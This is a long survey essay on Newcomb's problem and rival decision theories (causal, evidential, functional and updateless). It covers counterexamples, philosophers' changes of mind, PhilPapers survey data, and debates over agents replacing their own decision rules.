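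In the first decision, you raise your hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. You should raise it. In the second, you care a lot whether H is true and slightly prefer to keep your hand down. Since you can't affect what happened in 1900, a two-boxer should keep her hand down, just as she takes the extra $1,000.

Elga's proof covers any theory that evaluates an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that you perform it. Evidential decision theory and all the best-known causal theories have this form.

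1. Suppose that you raise your hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose instead that you keep it down. If H is true, D must be false, so H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
3. To recommend raising your hand in the first decision, the theory must make D more probable on the first supposition than the falsity of D is on the second.
4. H is then more probable if you suppose that you raise your hand than if you suppose that you keep it down. If you care enough about H, the theory tells you to raise your hand in the second decision too.

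For example, if H is 60% likely on the first supposition and 40% likely on the second, the theory gives the one-boxer's answer whenever you value H more than five times as much as keeping your hand down.

A causal theorist must therefore reject one of the two answers or adopt a different kind of theory, such as Wedgwood's. According to Elga, Joyce has argued that a case very like the second is not the sort of decision to which the argument for two-boxing applies. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, exclude combinations of acts and circumstances that the laws rule out. In the arm-raising bet, that removes the $10 prize and the $10 loss, leaving only the sensible bet. But *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022) questions whether their theory always recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Kment proposes using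 EDT on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your act, using CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weighting the two results by how likely you think each assumption is. He accepts that his theory disagrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) disputes the proof's assumption that a causal theorist starts from the same probabilities in both decisions. She argues that the theorist need not do so, because deliberation changes an agent's beliefs.

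### A seller who predicts the buyer

In the determinism cases, the agent has to hold strong views about physics. The example in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) requires only a seller who is fairly good at predicting people. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

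Whatever she predicted, at least one box contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. But the box he buys is full only 25% of the time, so he loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. Under EDT, he would keep his dollar.

The buyer still buys a box after his beliefs settle, because once he considers the two boxes equally likely to be full, each looks worth $0.50 more than it costs. He also buys one under benchmark theory, which penalises walking away for missing a full box. Spencer's envelope case raised a similar difficulty, but the player there only missed out on $40, whereas this buyer loses his own money.

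A causal theorist may object that "he loses on average" relies on the evidential expectation, whose relevance is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, as an outsider would, expects the purchase to lose him $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

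The buyer could defend himself by being unpredictable. If he chose by tossing an ordinary coin, the seller would lose money, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never requires him to do so. The seller can also empty the boxes if she can see that he is choosing at random. She doesn't have to predict especially well, either. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. According to CDT, one of them would still have an expected profit of at least 5 cents, but the buyer would lose an average of about 5.5 cents. People are often that predictable. One program that plays rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

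Another possible defence of the Monday payment compares it to Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but would two-box afterwards. She can justify the change because she can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. He treats the choice differently on Tuesday only because it has become his present choice.

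The causal decision theorist could instead follow the plan he would have chosen on Monday. That saves the $0.20, but he would still buy a box if the seller offered the boxes without warning. Following earlier plans also makes irrelevant earlier choices matter. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the plan that looked best at his first decision, he one-boxes only because he had the peppermint decision to make before the prediction.

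Oesterheld and Conitzer find more promise in a version of CDT that uses several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across them, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does. For each box, there is a set on which it is probably empty, so the buyer declines both. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on every set, so the buyer still takes both boxes. This version keeps the causal theorist's main verdict but gives up the single set of probabilities that Savage's theory requires.

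### What the cases changed

Egan reports that counterexamples changed his mind twice. He writes that "many philosophers (myself included)" became causal theorists because EDT gives bad advice in cases like the smoker's. He then rejected CDT because of cases like Paul's. He didn't return to EDT, because he still thought the smoking case refuted it, and he had no replacement for CDT: "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place." He is an exception to Zappia's claim that people reject a normative theory only when they have a rival, though rivals to CDT began to appear within a few years.

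Most causal theorists who responded tried to keep the theory or its advice to two-box. Joyce says that he is explaining CDT, not changing it. But he admits that causal theorists, including Lewis, often wrote as if only an agent's initial beliefs mattered. He attributes this to their focus on Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing looks better whatever the agent believes. Many statements of the theory therefore lacked the requirement to use all free information, even if it fits their spirit. Elga still calls himself a causal decision theorist. He doesn't say which of his three assumptions he would give up, and says he finds each so appealing that he wishes he did not have to choose.

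There is less evidence that causal theorists have become evidential ones. Fusco writes that Egan's point is "widely discussed and widely accepted", and that many think the debate has turned against CDT. Huttegger reports that several contemporary philosophers lean towards evidentialism. Neither names anyone who left CDT for EDT because of these cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they don't say they ever accepted the theory. *Smokers and psychos* gives one reason an evidentialist might not expect converts from Egan's cases. Anyone who accepts its argument and still two-boxes has already rejected the reasoning on which Paul should refrain.

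## Who has changed sides on Newcomb's problem

The counterexamples made some philosophers doubt causal decision theory, but there is little sign that they turned two-boxers into one-boxers. Spohn is the clearest case of a philosopher who made that switch, though he says he is still a causal decision theorist.

### Spohn's change of mind

Spohn worked out his own version of the causal theory in 1976 and was "an ardent two-boxer" from then on. When one-boxers asked why he wasn't rich, he gave the standard answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Some years before he published his reversal in 2012, that answer began to sound "self-pitying" to him. He decided that it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". He presented a first version of the 2012 paper in April 2003, so he had probably changed his mind by then.

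The argument from winnings was therefore part of why he changed his mind. But he wanted to keep the causal theory, so he needed a reason to one-box that a causal theorist could accept. He found one by separating the player's decision from the act of reaching for the boxes.

Eells had made the same separation in his defence of two-boxing, but he had an earlier fact about the player cause both her decision and the prediction. Spohn supposes instead that the decision causes both the prediction and the act. If deciding to one-box gives a 99% chance of the million and deciding to two-box gives a 1% chance, the first decision produces an expected $990,000 and the second $11,000. The evidential formula gives the same figures, but here they measure what the decision causes, so causal decision theory recommends deciding to one-box.

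Spohn uses smoking to illustrate the difference. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

The main objection is that this changes the problem. In Nozick's story the player can hear about the boxes after the prediction, and a decision she makes then comes too late to cause it. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. She discovers the commitment by deliberating, and the predictor could have foreseen it from her consistently rational behaviour. Spohn admits this may be the weak part of his account and thinks his model works better for the toxin puzzle, in which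 someone offers a reward for forming an intention in advance.

I think the weakness is serious, because the model gives no reason to one-box now to a player who looks for such a commitment and finds none, or finds that she was always going to take both boxes. Even a committed one-boxer could gain $1,000 by going back on her decision. Spohn rules this out by defining a real decision as one that the player refuses to reconsider. A two-boxer can agree that it would have been good to be a committed one-boxer and still deny that this is a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

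### Jeffrey's repairs to his own theory

Spohn points out that Jeffrey, who founded evidential decision theory, changed his mind several times. In 1965 Jeffrey saw no effective difference between preferring an act as news and preferring it as an act, because the agent "makes the news". This view implies one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which no one had yet published. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his formula does not always pick the right act.

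In the second edition of his book, in 1983, Jeffrey added a requirement that he called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that the agent has chosen it. Skyrms gives a precise version. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

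U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values in Newcomb's problem are as follows.

| What she assumes she has chosen | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxing | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who assumes that she has chosen to one-box would do better to two-box, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey could therefore recommend two-boxing and keep most of his theory.

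But he had wanted a theory that did not mention causes, and Skyrms's definition relies on them. To calculate U(B | A), the agent has to identify states of the world that her act does not influence. Joyce likewise concludes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory.

The requirement also gives no answer in some cases. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because whichever one the man assumes he has chosen, the other looks better. Skyrms describes a nice demon, who rewards a player for choosing as predicted. Both of the player's acts are then ratifiable, even if one pays twice as much as the other.

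Jeffrey looked back on these changes in *Decision*, an undated chapter whose latest reference is from 1993. He says that he had accepted Newcomb problems as real decisions and two-boxing as the correct answer. He adds that ratifiability broke down in certain cases, and that he recast it in papers of 1988 and 1993. In the chapter he takes a new position, that people who face Newcomb problems have no decision to make. He compares the problem to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs endlessly in a loop, where each step looks possible but the whole staircase is impossible.

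In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), Slezak dates this last change to 2004. But the chapter already contains the comparison with Escher, so Jeffrey may have reached the view about ten years earlier. Spohn cites a 1996 paper among the texts in which Jeffrey changed his mind.

### Why Jeffrey thought there was nothing to decide

Jeffrey's first argument is that the story gives the player too much information. Suppose she believes that 99% of two-boxers find the opaque box empty, that 1% of one-boxers do, and that 99% of the people who face an empty box take both. Let A be two-boxing and B be the opaque box's being empty. The laws of probability then fix her odds of two-boxing:

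P(A) / P(not A) = P(A | B) × P(B | not A) / (P(not A | B) × P(B | A)) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1.

She must give herself exactly a 50% chance of two-boxing. But as she makes up her mind, that probability has to move towards 0 or 1, so she cannot keep all three beliefs. In an ordinary decision, she would keep her beliefs about what follows from each act and let the others change.

A two-boxer can answer that the puzzle requires only the first two beliefs. The player must know how often the box is empty for each choice, but she doesn't need a fixed opinion about what people facing an empty box will do.

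In Jeffrey's other, more interesting argument, the player's choice and the prediction are two draws from one urn, which contains one-box and two-box tickets in unknown proportions. At first, the player considers every proportion equally likely, so the probability that the predictor drew a one-box ticket is 2/3 if she draws one herself and 1/3 if she draws a two-box ticket. On the evidential formula, one-boxing is then worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000. But as she deliberates, she becomes surer which kind of ticket fills the urn, and her own draw becomes weaker evidence of the predictor's. Once her draw changes the probability of the million by less than 0.001, two-boxing is worth more by the same formula.

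The urn stands for whatever hidden feature of the player drives both her choice and the prediction. In Jeffrey's view, she lacks knowledge of that feature, and finding it out is not the same as deciding. He says the same of a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In his example, smokers with the gene have a 90% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of cancer, while those without it have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. While she thinks it 30% likely that she has the gene, quitting scores 1.8 units higher than smoking on the evidential formula. If she were sure that she had the gene, smoking would score 4.2 units higher, and if she were sure that she didn't, it would score 4.96 units higher.

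Jeffrey concludes that this smoker would be foolish to quit, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that quitting is not one of her options. He explains that she merely prefers one outcome of a gamble her genes have already committed her to, but then it is unclear why the other outcome would be foolish.

Joyce replies that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her own acts that outweighs the correlations she started with. If she decides to take both boxes, that decision is better evidence of what she will do than any statistic about people like her.

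If Newcomb problems are not decisions, they are not counterexamples to Jeffrey's 1965 formula, and he says in the chapter that the formula is then adequate. His last change of mind thus let him return to his first theory. Like Savage's reversal on Allais's gambles, it protected the theory he was known for, which is a reason to give his testimony less weight. But he had already made a substantial concession in 1983, when he accepted that the formula could be wrong. In his own texts, he changes his rule and his view of the problem but never switches between one-boxing and two-boxing.

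### Nozick's weighted average

Nozick had sided with dominance in 1969, though he was never satisfied that this settled Newcomb's problem. In his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, he proposed to use both theories at once. Each act gets a decision value,

DV(A) = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × V(A),

where U is its causal value, V is its evidential value, and w is the weight the agent gives to causal reasoning. (Nozick also added a term for what an act symbolises, which makes no difference here.)

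Nozick observed that people on both sides waver when the sums change. Many two-boxers would leave the clear box if it contained only $1, and many one-boxers would take it if it contained $900,000. Neither theory allows for this, since a causal theorist should take even the $1, and an evidentialist facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time should leave even the $900,000. He concluded from this that people do not fully trust either kind of reasoning and are right not to.

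The table shows the choices of someone who gives causal reasoning a weight of 0.9.

| In the clear box | Weighted causal advantage of two-boxing | Weighted evidential advantage of one-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.90 | $97,999.90 | one box |
| $1,000 | $900 | $97,900 | one box |
| $900,000 | $810,000 | $8,000 | both boxes |

The rule fits the wavering, but it favors one-boxing much more than it appears to. Under it, at the usual stakes, a player should two-box only if she gives causal reasoning more than about 99.9% of the weight. A two-boxer who thinks evidence about the past is no reason to act will not accept that a small doubt should cost her $1,000. She can also explain the wavering differently, since most people would give up a dollar to avoid worrying about a million. The rule also does not specify what the weights should be.

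Nozick only partly changed his mind. After more than twenty years, he gave evidential reasons some weight again because of how people respond to variations on a case, which was also what had led him to reject the evidential rule in the 1960s. The philosopher Terence Horgan also moved toward a middle position, but from the one-boxing side. He defended one-boxing in 1981, then called the dispute a stalemate in a 1985 paper.

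### What philosophers answered in 2009 and 2020

A handful of published reversals cannot show how often people change their minds. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020. According to its *Survey Results* for all respondents in 2020, 31% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% two-boxing. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, more than for any other main question.

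The 2020 survey covered a much wider group than the first, so a fair comparison has to use either similar departments or the same people. The figures below are lower because they count those who skipped the question.

| Group | Year | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| Comparable departments | 2020 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
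| Same people | 2009 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| Same people | 2020 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

In the comparable departments, two-boxing gained half a percentage point on one-boxing. But among the people who answered the survey both times, neither answer gained on the other.

The totals are consistent with either a few people or many having changed their minds. The percentages fit a group of 337 people, in which case one-boxers fell from 78 to 73 and two-boxers from 118 to 113. At least ten people must then have changed their answer. But the totals would be the same if all 78 original one-boxers had switched to two-boxing, 73 two-boxers had switched to one-boxing, and ten other two-boxers had stopped giving either answer. We could tell these cases apart only if someone published how many people gave each combination of earlier and later answers.

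Some of the changes may also not be changes of view, because "Other or no answer" covers people who thought the question unclear, accepted neither option or were in a hurry. The 337 are just over a third of the 931 philosophers surveyed in 2009, so they may not be representative.

Still, the figures rule out a large net shift among these people. Most of the debate over Egan's psychopath button took place in the eleven years between the surveys, as did Ahmed's main arguments for the evidential theory and Spohn's reversal. If those arguments persuaded many two-boxers in this group to one-box, about as many people must have moved in the opposite direction.

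### Decision theorists and everyone else

Specialists are more united. Of 48 decision theorists in the 2020 survey, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. In 2009, 61% of 31 specialists chose two boxes and 26% chose one. The increase in two-boxing could easily be due to chance in groups this small, and the two groups were not the same people.

The gap between specialists and others is larger. Among those who picked a side in the 2020 survey, about 78% of decision theorists were two-boxers, compared with about 56% of all respondents. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-box, as a two-boxer might say, but the gap could also arise without anyone changing their mind, if two-boxers were more likely to become decision theorists. For example, suppose a group of philosophy students contains 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers. If 1% of the one-boxers and 3.5% of the two-boxers become decision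 theorists, the field will have 10 one-boxers and 35 two-boxers, so about 78% will be two-boxers, as in the survey.

Students who find two-boxing absurd may choose other specialties, and supervisors may encourage students who share their own starting assumptions. Studying decision theory could even move people towards one-boxing, if these selection effects are strong enough to hide the shift. The PhilPapers surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations because they lack responses from the same people before and after studying decision theory.

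People outside philosophy have usually preferred one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a more recent study, reviews the earlier results. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of 19 participants would one-box. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky replaced the mysterious being with a computer program that made its predictions from a database, to make it clearer that a choice could not affect the past, and 26 of 40 participants one-boxed.

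The newer study included two original surveys. Most people one-boxed in the first, but most two-boxed in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that the choice could affect the earlier prediction. The study suggests that the better an experimenter rules out such backwards causation, the more people two-box. If so, part of the gap between decision theorists and others may come from how they understand the story. Someone who thinks her choice might cause the prediction has a causal reason to one-box, and she can switch to two-boxing once she learns that the problem rules this out, without hearing any argument about rationality.

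The study also tested whether ordinary two-boxers reason as causal theorists do. Joyce and others hold that a two-boxer should choose both boxes but be glad to learn that she had taken only one, because that would mean she was probably rich. The researchers therefore asked people what they would choose and what they would prefer to learn they had chosen. The two-boxers did not make this distinction, which causal theorists consider essential to defending two-boxing.

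## Agents that would choose to replace their own decision rule

If someone who follows CDT hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her, and can change how she makes decisions, then by CDT's standards she should stop following CDT. Many critics think a correct theory of rational choice could not have that implication. The main replies already appear in a 1980s debate about intentions and promises.

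### A toxin, a desert and a robbery

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, the money arrives in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

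The million gives you a reason to intend to drink, but by the afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. His car breaks down in a desert at night, and he promises the only other driver a reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, and he cannot lie convincingly, so the driver doesn't believe him and leaves him there. The theory that a rational person does whatever is best for himself implies both that this man should become trustworthy if he can and that keeping his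 promise would be irrational.

Parfit denied that this refutes the theory. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. On any plausible theory, it is rational for the man to take the drug and irrational for him to act as he does under its influence, so a true theory can advise people to make themselves irrational.

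He also argued that if a theory implies we should adopt a belief that conflicts with it, this is no evidence for the belief. Suppose the self-interest theory implies that we should make ourselves believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. If the theory is true, this belief is false, because the two conflict. If the theory is false, the fact that it implies we should adopt the belief doesn't support the belief. For the same reason, we can't infer that one-boxing is rational from the fact that CDT implies we should become one-boxers. A critic of CDT needs the separate premise that a correct theory never implies we should replace it, and the robbery example shows that this premise is false unless the critic restricts it.

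### Gauthier's two answers

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a disposition worth having is worth acting on. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* argues that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with similar people, because such people do best. Once you have become one, it is rational to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit you more. On this view, the man in the desert should pay his driver. But the drugged man's disposition also benefited him, and hardly anyone would call his behaviour rational.

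Gauthier narrowed the claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh, he still held that the right way to deliberate is whichever makes your life go best, but added that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect doing so to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. On this view, the man who got home should still pay, since a ride at the agreed price is better than a night in the desert, and someone who won Kavka's million should drink the toxin.

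The revised view treats threats differently. Suppose a shopkeeper vows to burn down the whole street, including his own shop, if a rival opens next door. The rival opens anyway. Starting the fire would leave the shopkeeper worse off than if he had never made the threat, so on the revised view he shouldn't do it. This is more sensible than the 1986 principle, which seems to require him to carry out the threat if making it was a good bet at the time. The drawback is that a rival who can predict him will ignore the threat.

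### A rule that depends on the date

Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time will scan an agent on Tuesday and offer her the two boxes on Thursday. On Monday, she can rewrite her own decision rule. She can expect $990,000 as a one-boxer and $11,000 as a two-boxer. Because the rewrite will influence the prediction, according to CDT, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing is worth $979,000 to her, and she should pay any price below that.

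If she gets the chance only on Wednesday, the scan has already happened. Becoming a one-boxer can't put money in the box, and it would make her leave $1,000 behind on Thursday, so under CDT she should refuse the rewrite even if it is free.

| When she rewrites her rule | Best new rule according to CDT | What she does on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | one-box if the scan came after Monday | takes one box |
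| Wednesday | one-box if the scan came after Wednesday | takes both boxes |

The same theory, applied by an agent with the same goals, thus produces two successors that would choose differently when faced with the same boxes. The Monday rule's date also never changes. Years later, she would still take both boxes if the predictor had scanned her on the Sunday, but only one if the scan was on the Tuesday, though the two games are otherwise alike.

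A causal theorist can reply that the date matters because it determines what she could still influence. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) reports that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent would change her rule for future problems and keep CDT for those already under way. Parfit's robbery supports them, since paying on Monday is like taking the drug. But this reply makes it hard to call the new rule an improvement, because if the successor chosen on Monday corrects a mistake in CDT, the one chosen on Wednesday still contains that mistake.

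### Recommending oneself

Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule would choose itself. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) made the question precise using complete plans, each of which specifies a choice for every decision an agent might face. Given the agent's beliefs and values, a rule recommends itself to her if it ranks the plan she would carry out by following the rule at least as high as any other.

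Meacham sets aside three kinds of cases in which even a good decision rule should fail to recommend itself, because the agent's reason for replacing it isn't a fault in the rule. Someone may know that a coin landed heads but expect to forget it before she can bet, so she would do better with a rule that always bets on heads. Someone who cares about other people's happiness may expect to care only about money later. And an alcoholic may rank going to the bar without drinking above staying at home, but expect to give in if she goes.

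EDT and CDT both fail in other cases. Before an evidentialist sees what is in two transparent boxes, she would prefer to be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind, whatever she sees. For CDT, Meacham uses an example in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes, one at a time and faster and faster. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 and must leave Eden. Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, whatever she does with the others, so CDT tells her to take each piece. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule that stopped after 100 pieces would have given her almost the whole apple and let her stay.

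Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the example, blame Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan. If she could, CDT would tell her to commit to a finite number of pieces. Meacham answers that this only describes how she would fare in a different situation. This defense of CDT would work if no rule could protect an agent who can't bind herself, but some rules can. One tells her to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, given her initial beliefs and values. She can follow this rule without willpower or a prior plan.

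Meacham acknowledges that this rule has problems of its own. If the alcoholic follows it, he goes to the bar. The rule also seems to require an adult to act on the values she started out with, so Meacham offers a version that uses her current values and her best guess about her early beliefs. He claims only that failing to recommend itself counts against a theory, and allows that a form of standard decision theory may still be the best available.

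### Choosing the output of a procedure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, wanted a single decision rule that an agent could follow without having to bind itself in advance or rewrite the rule. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, given that anything else that computes the same function will get the same output.

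Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) compare the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator influences the other, but if both work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. An accurate predictor has in effect run the agent's reasoning in advance, so when she imagines taking one box, she should imagine the predictor's model of her doing the same. In the smoking problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but it doesn't run her reasoning, so she holds it fixed when she imagines each choice. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, a combination that neither causal decision theory (CDT) nor the usual form of evidential decision theory (EDT) allows.

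Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the commitments a follower of CDT would make fit this distinction. She would commit in advance to one-boxing but not to giving up smoking, because only the first commitment would help her.

FDT and EDT also give different recommendations about a letter from an honest but greedy predictor. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends the letter only in two cases: if there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or if there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so under EDT she should pay. Under FDT she should not, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, people who would pay receive the letter 99% of the time and lose an average of $990.

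FDT differs from both older theories, CDT and EDT, in a blackmail example. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Once she has received the demand, CDT and EDT recommend paying. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive the demand. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from such people 0.09% of the time, refusing costs them an average of $900, while people who would pay always lose $1,000. If his error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying.

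A victim who follows FDT does not want to switch to CDT even after she receives the demand, because she evaluates switching the same way she evaluates paying. Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, makes this explicit. It ranks policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation, by how good they looked before the agent observed anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT in terms of policies.

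Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020 with the story of Death in Damascus. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts where the man will be and fleeing costs $1,000, so under FDT the man stays and saves his money. He could also buy a truly random coin for $1, which would give him an even chance of escaping a death that he would pay $1,000,000 to avoid. Under CDT, he would turn the coin down, because he compares his options as if Death's location were independent of his choice, and one of the cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin. This is a strong objection to CDT, but a person can accept it without accepting FDT.

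### Criticisms of functional decision theory

An agent following FDT has to imagine her decision function giving an output that it mathematically cannot give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason this way, but they consider this a technical problem, because people manage to think about how others predict them.

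The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argued on LessWrong in 2019 that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. His example was a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it does the same sums as ours depends on what its users mean by the sign. MacAskill also imagined a series of cases between a gene that is merely correlated with one-boxing and a predictor who models the player in detail. FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere along the series, although each case differs only slightly from the next.

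In his best-known example, you must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill you if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left one, she would have put no bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are alone in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again. Under FDT, you should still take the box with the bomb.

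Defenders of FDT reply that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. Even if dying is as bad as losing $10 billion, the policy of taking the left box costs far less than a cent on average, while the other policy costs $100. That is a good reason to want, before the prediction, to be someone who would take the left box. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb when you choose. Gauthier's revised view handles this case better, because taking the left box would leave you worse off than if you had never been disposed to take it. But the same view implies that a blackmail victim should pay once the demand has arrived, which gives up the protection that made FDT attractive.

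Schwarz, who had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A man in his position who follows CDT stays childless and is happier.

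A defender of FDT can object that the comparison is unfair, since the second man owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. If his father had followed CDT, he would probably never have been born. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory leads them to do it. They admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. For example, followers of FDT always lose a game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. The game seems unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, but nobody has a general method for constructing the matching game for CDT. Until someone does, their claim about fair problems is hard to test.

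### What self-endorsement can establish

A bad rule can pass the test by luck, just because of how the options are worded. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent who uses it will keep it if the options are "keep this rule" and "replace this rule", but will give it up if the second option is instead called "abandon this rule".

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on results. They say everyone in the dispute would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory (FDT), because she would get more of what she wants. It would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case she believed them. Parfit's reply still applies, since a father in the robbery case would also be glad to hear that his daughter had the drug with her. The daughter's case is stranger than the robbery because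 predictors might be common and such robberies are rare, but that depends on the world she lives in.

Applying the test also requires choosing whose values to judge the successor by. Suppose that a machine will copy a selfish woman tonight, and that the copy who wakes in the left-hand room will be able to give up $1 so that the other gets $2. Today, the woman regards both copies as equally her future, so she wants the one on the left to give up the dollar. Tomorrow, the copy on the left will care only about herself and want to keep it. Both copies will be selfish in the same sense as the original, yet the original would choose to bind them to a rule that the one on the left would reject.

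Dai raised this problem of self-regarding values in 2023, in a LessWrong post about why his own theory, updateless decision theory, had made decision theory look more puzzling. The theory avoids the conflict by assuming that agents have no such values, but people seem to have them. He also didn't see how people, who can't read their own source code, should work out which other agents reason as they do. He wrote that he was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. Since he invented it, this is good evidence that he really had lost confidence in it.

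### Who was persuaded

Gauthier revised his principle but continued to defend acting on dispositions that are beneficial to have. Joyce and Burgess accepted that CDT recommends its own replacement but kept the theory. MacAskill and Schwarz studied FDT closely and rejected it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reported that FDT performed well against CDT and EDT in a simulation of evolution, but still described CDT as the standard theory. Such a simulation can show that followers of FDT do well in certain games, but most two-boxers never denied this.

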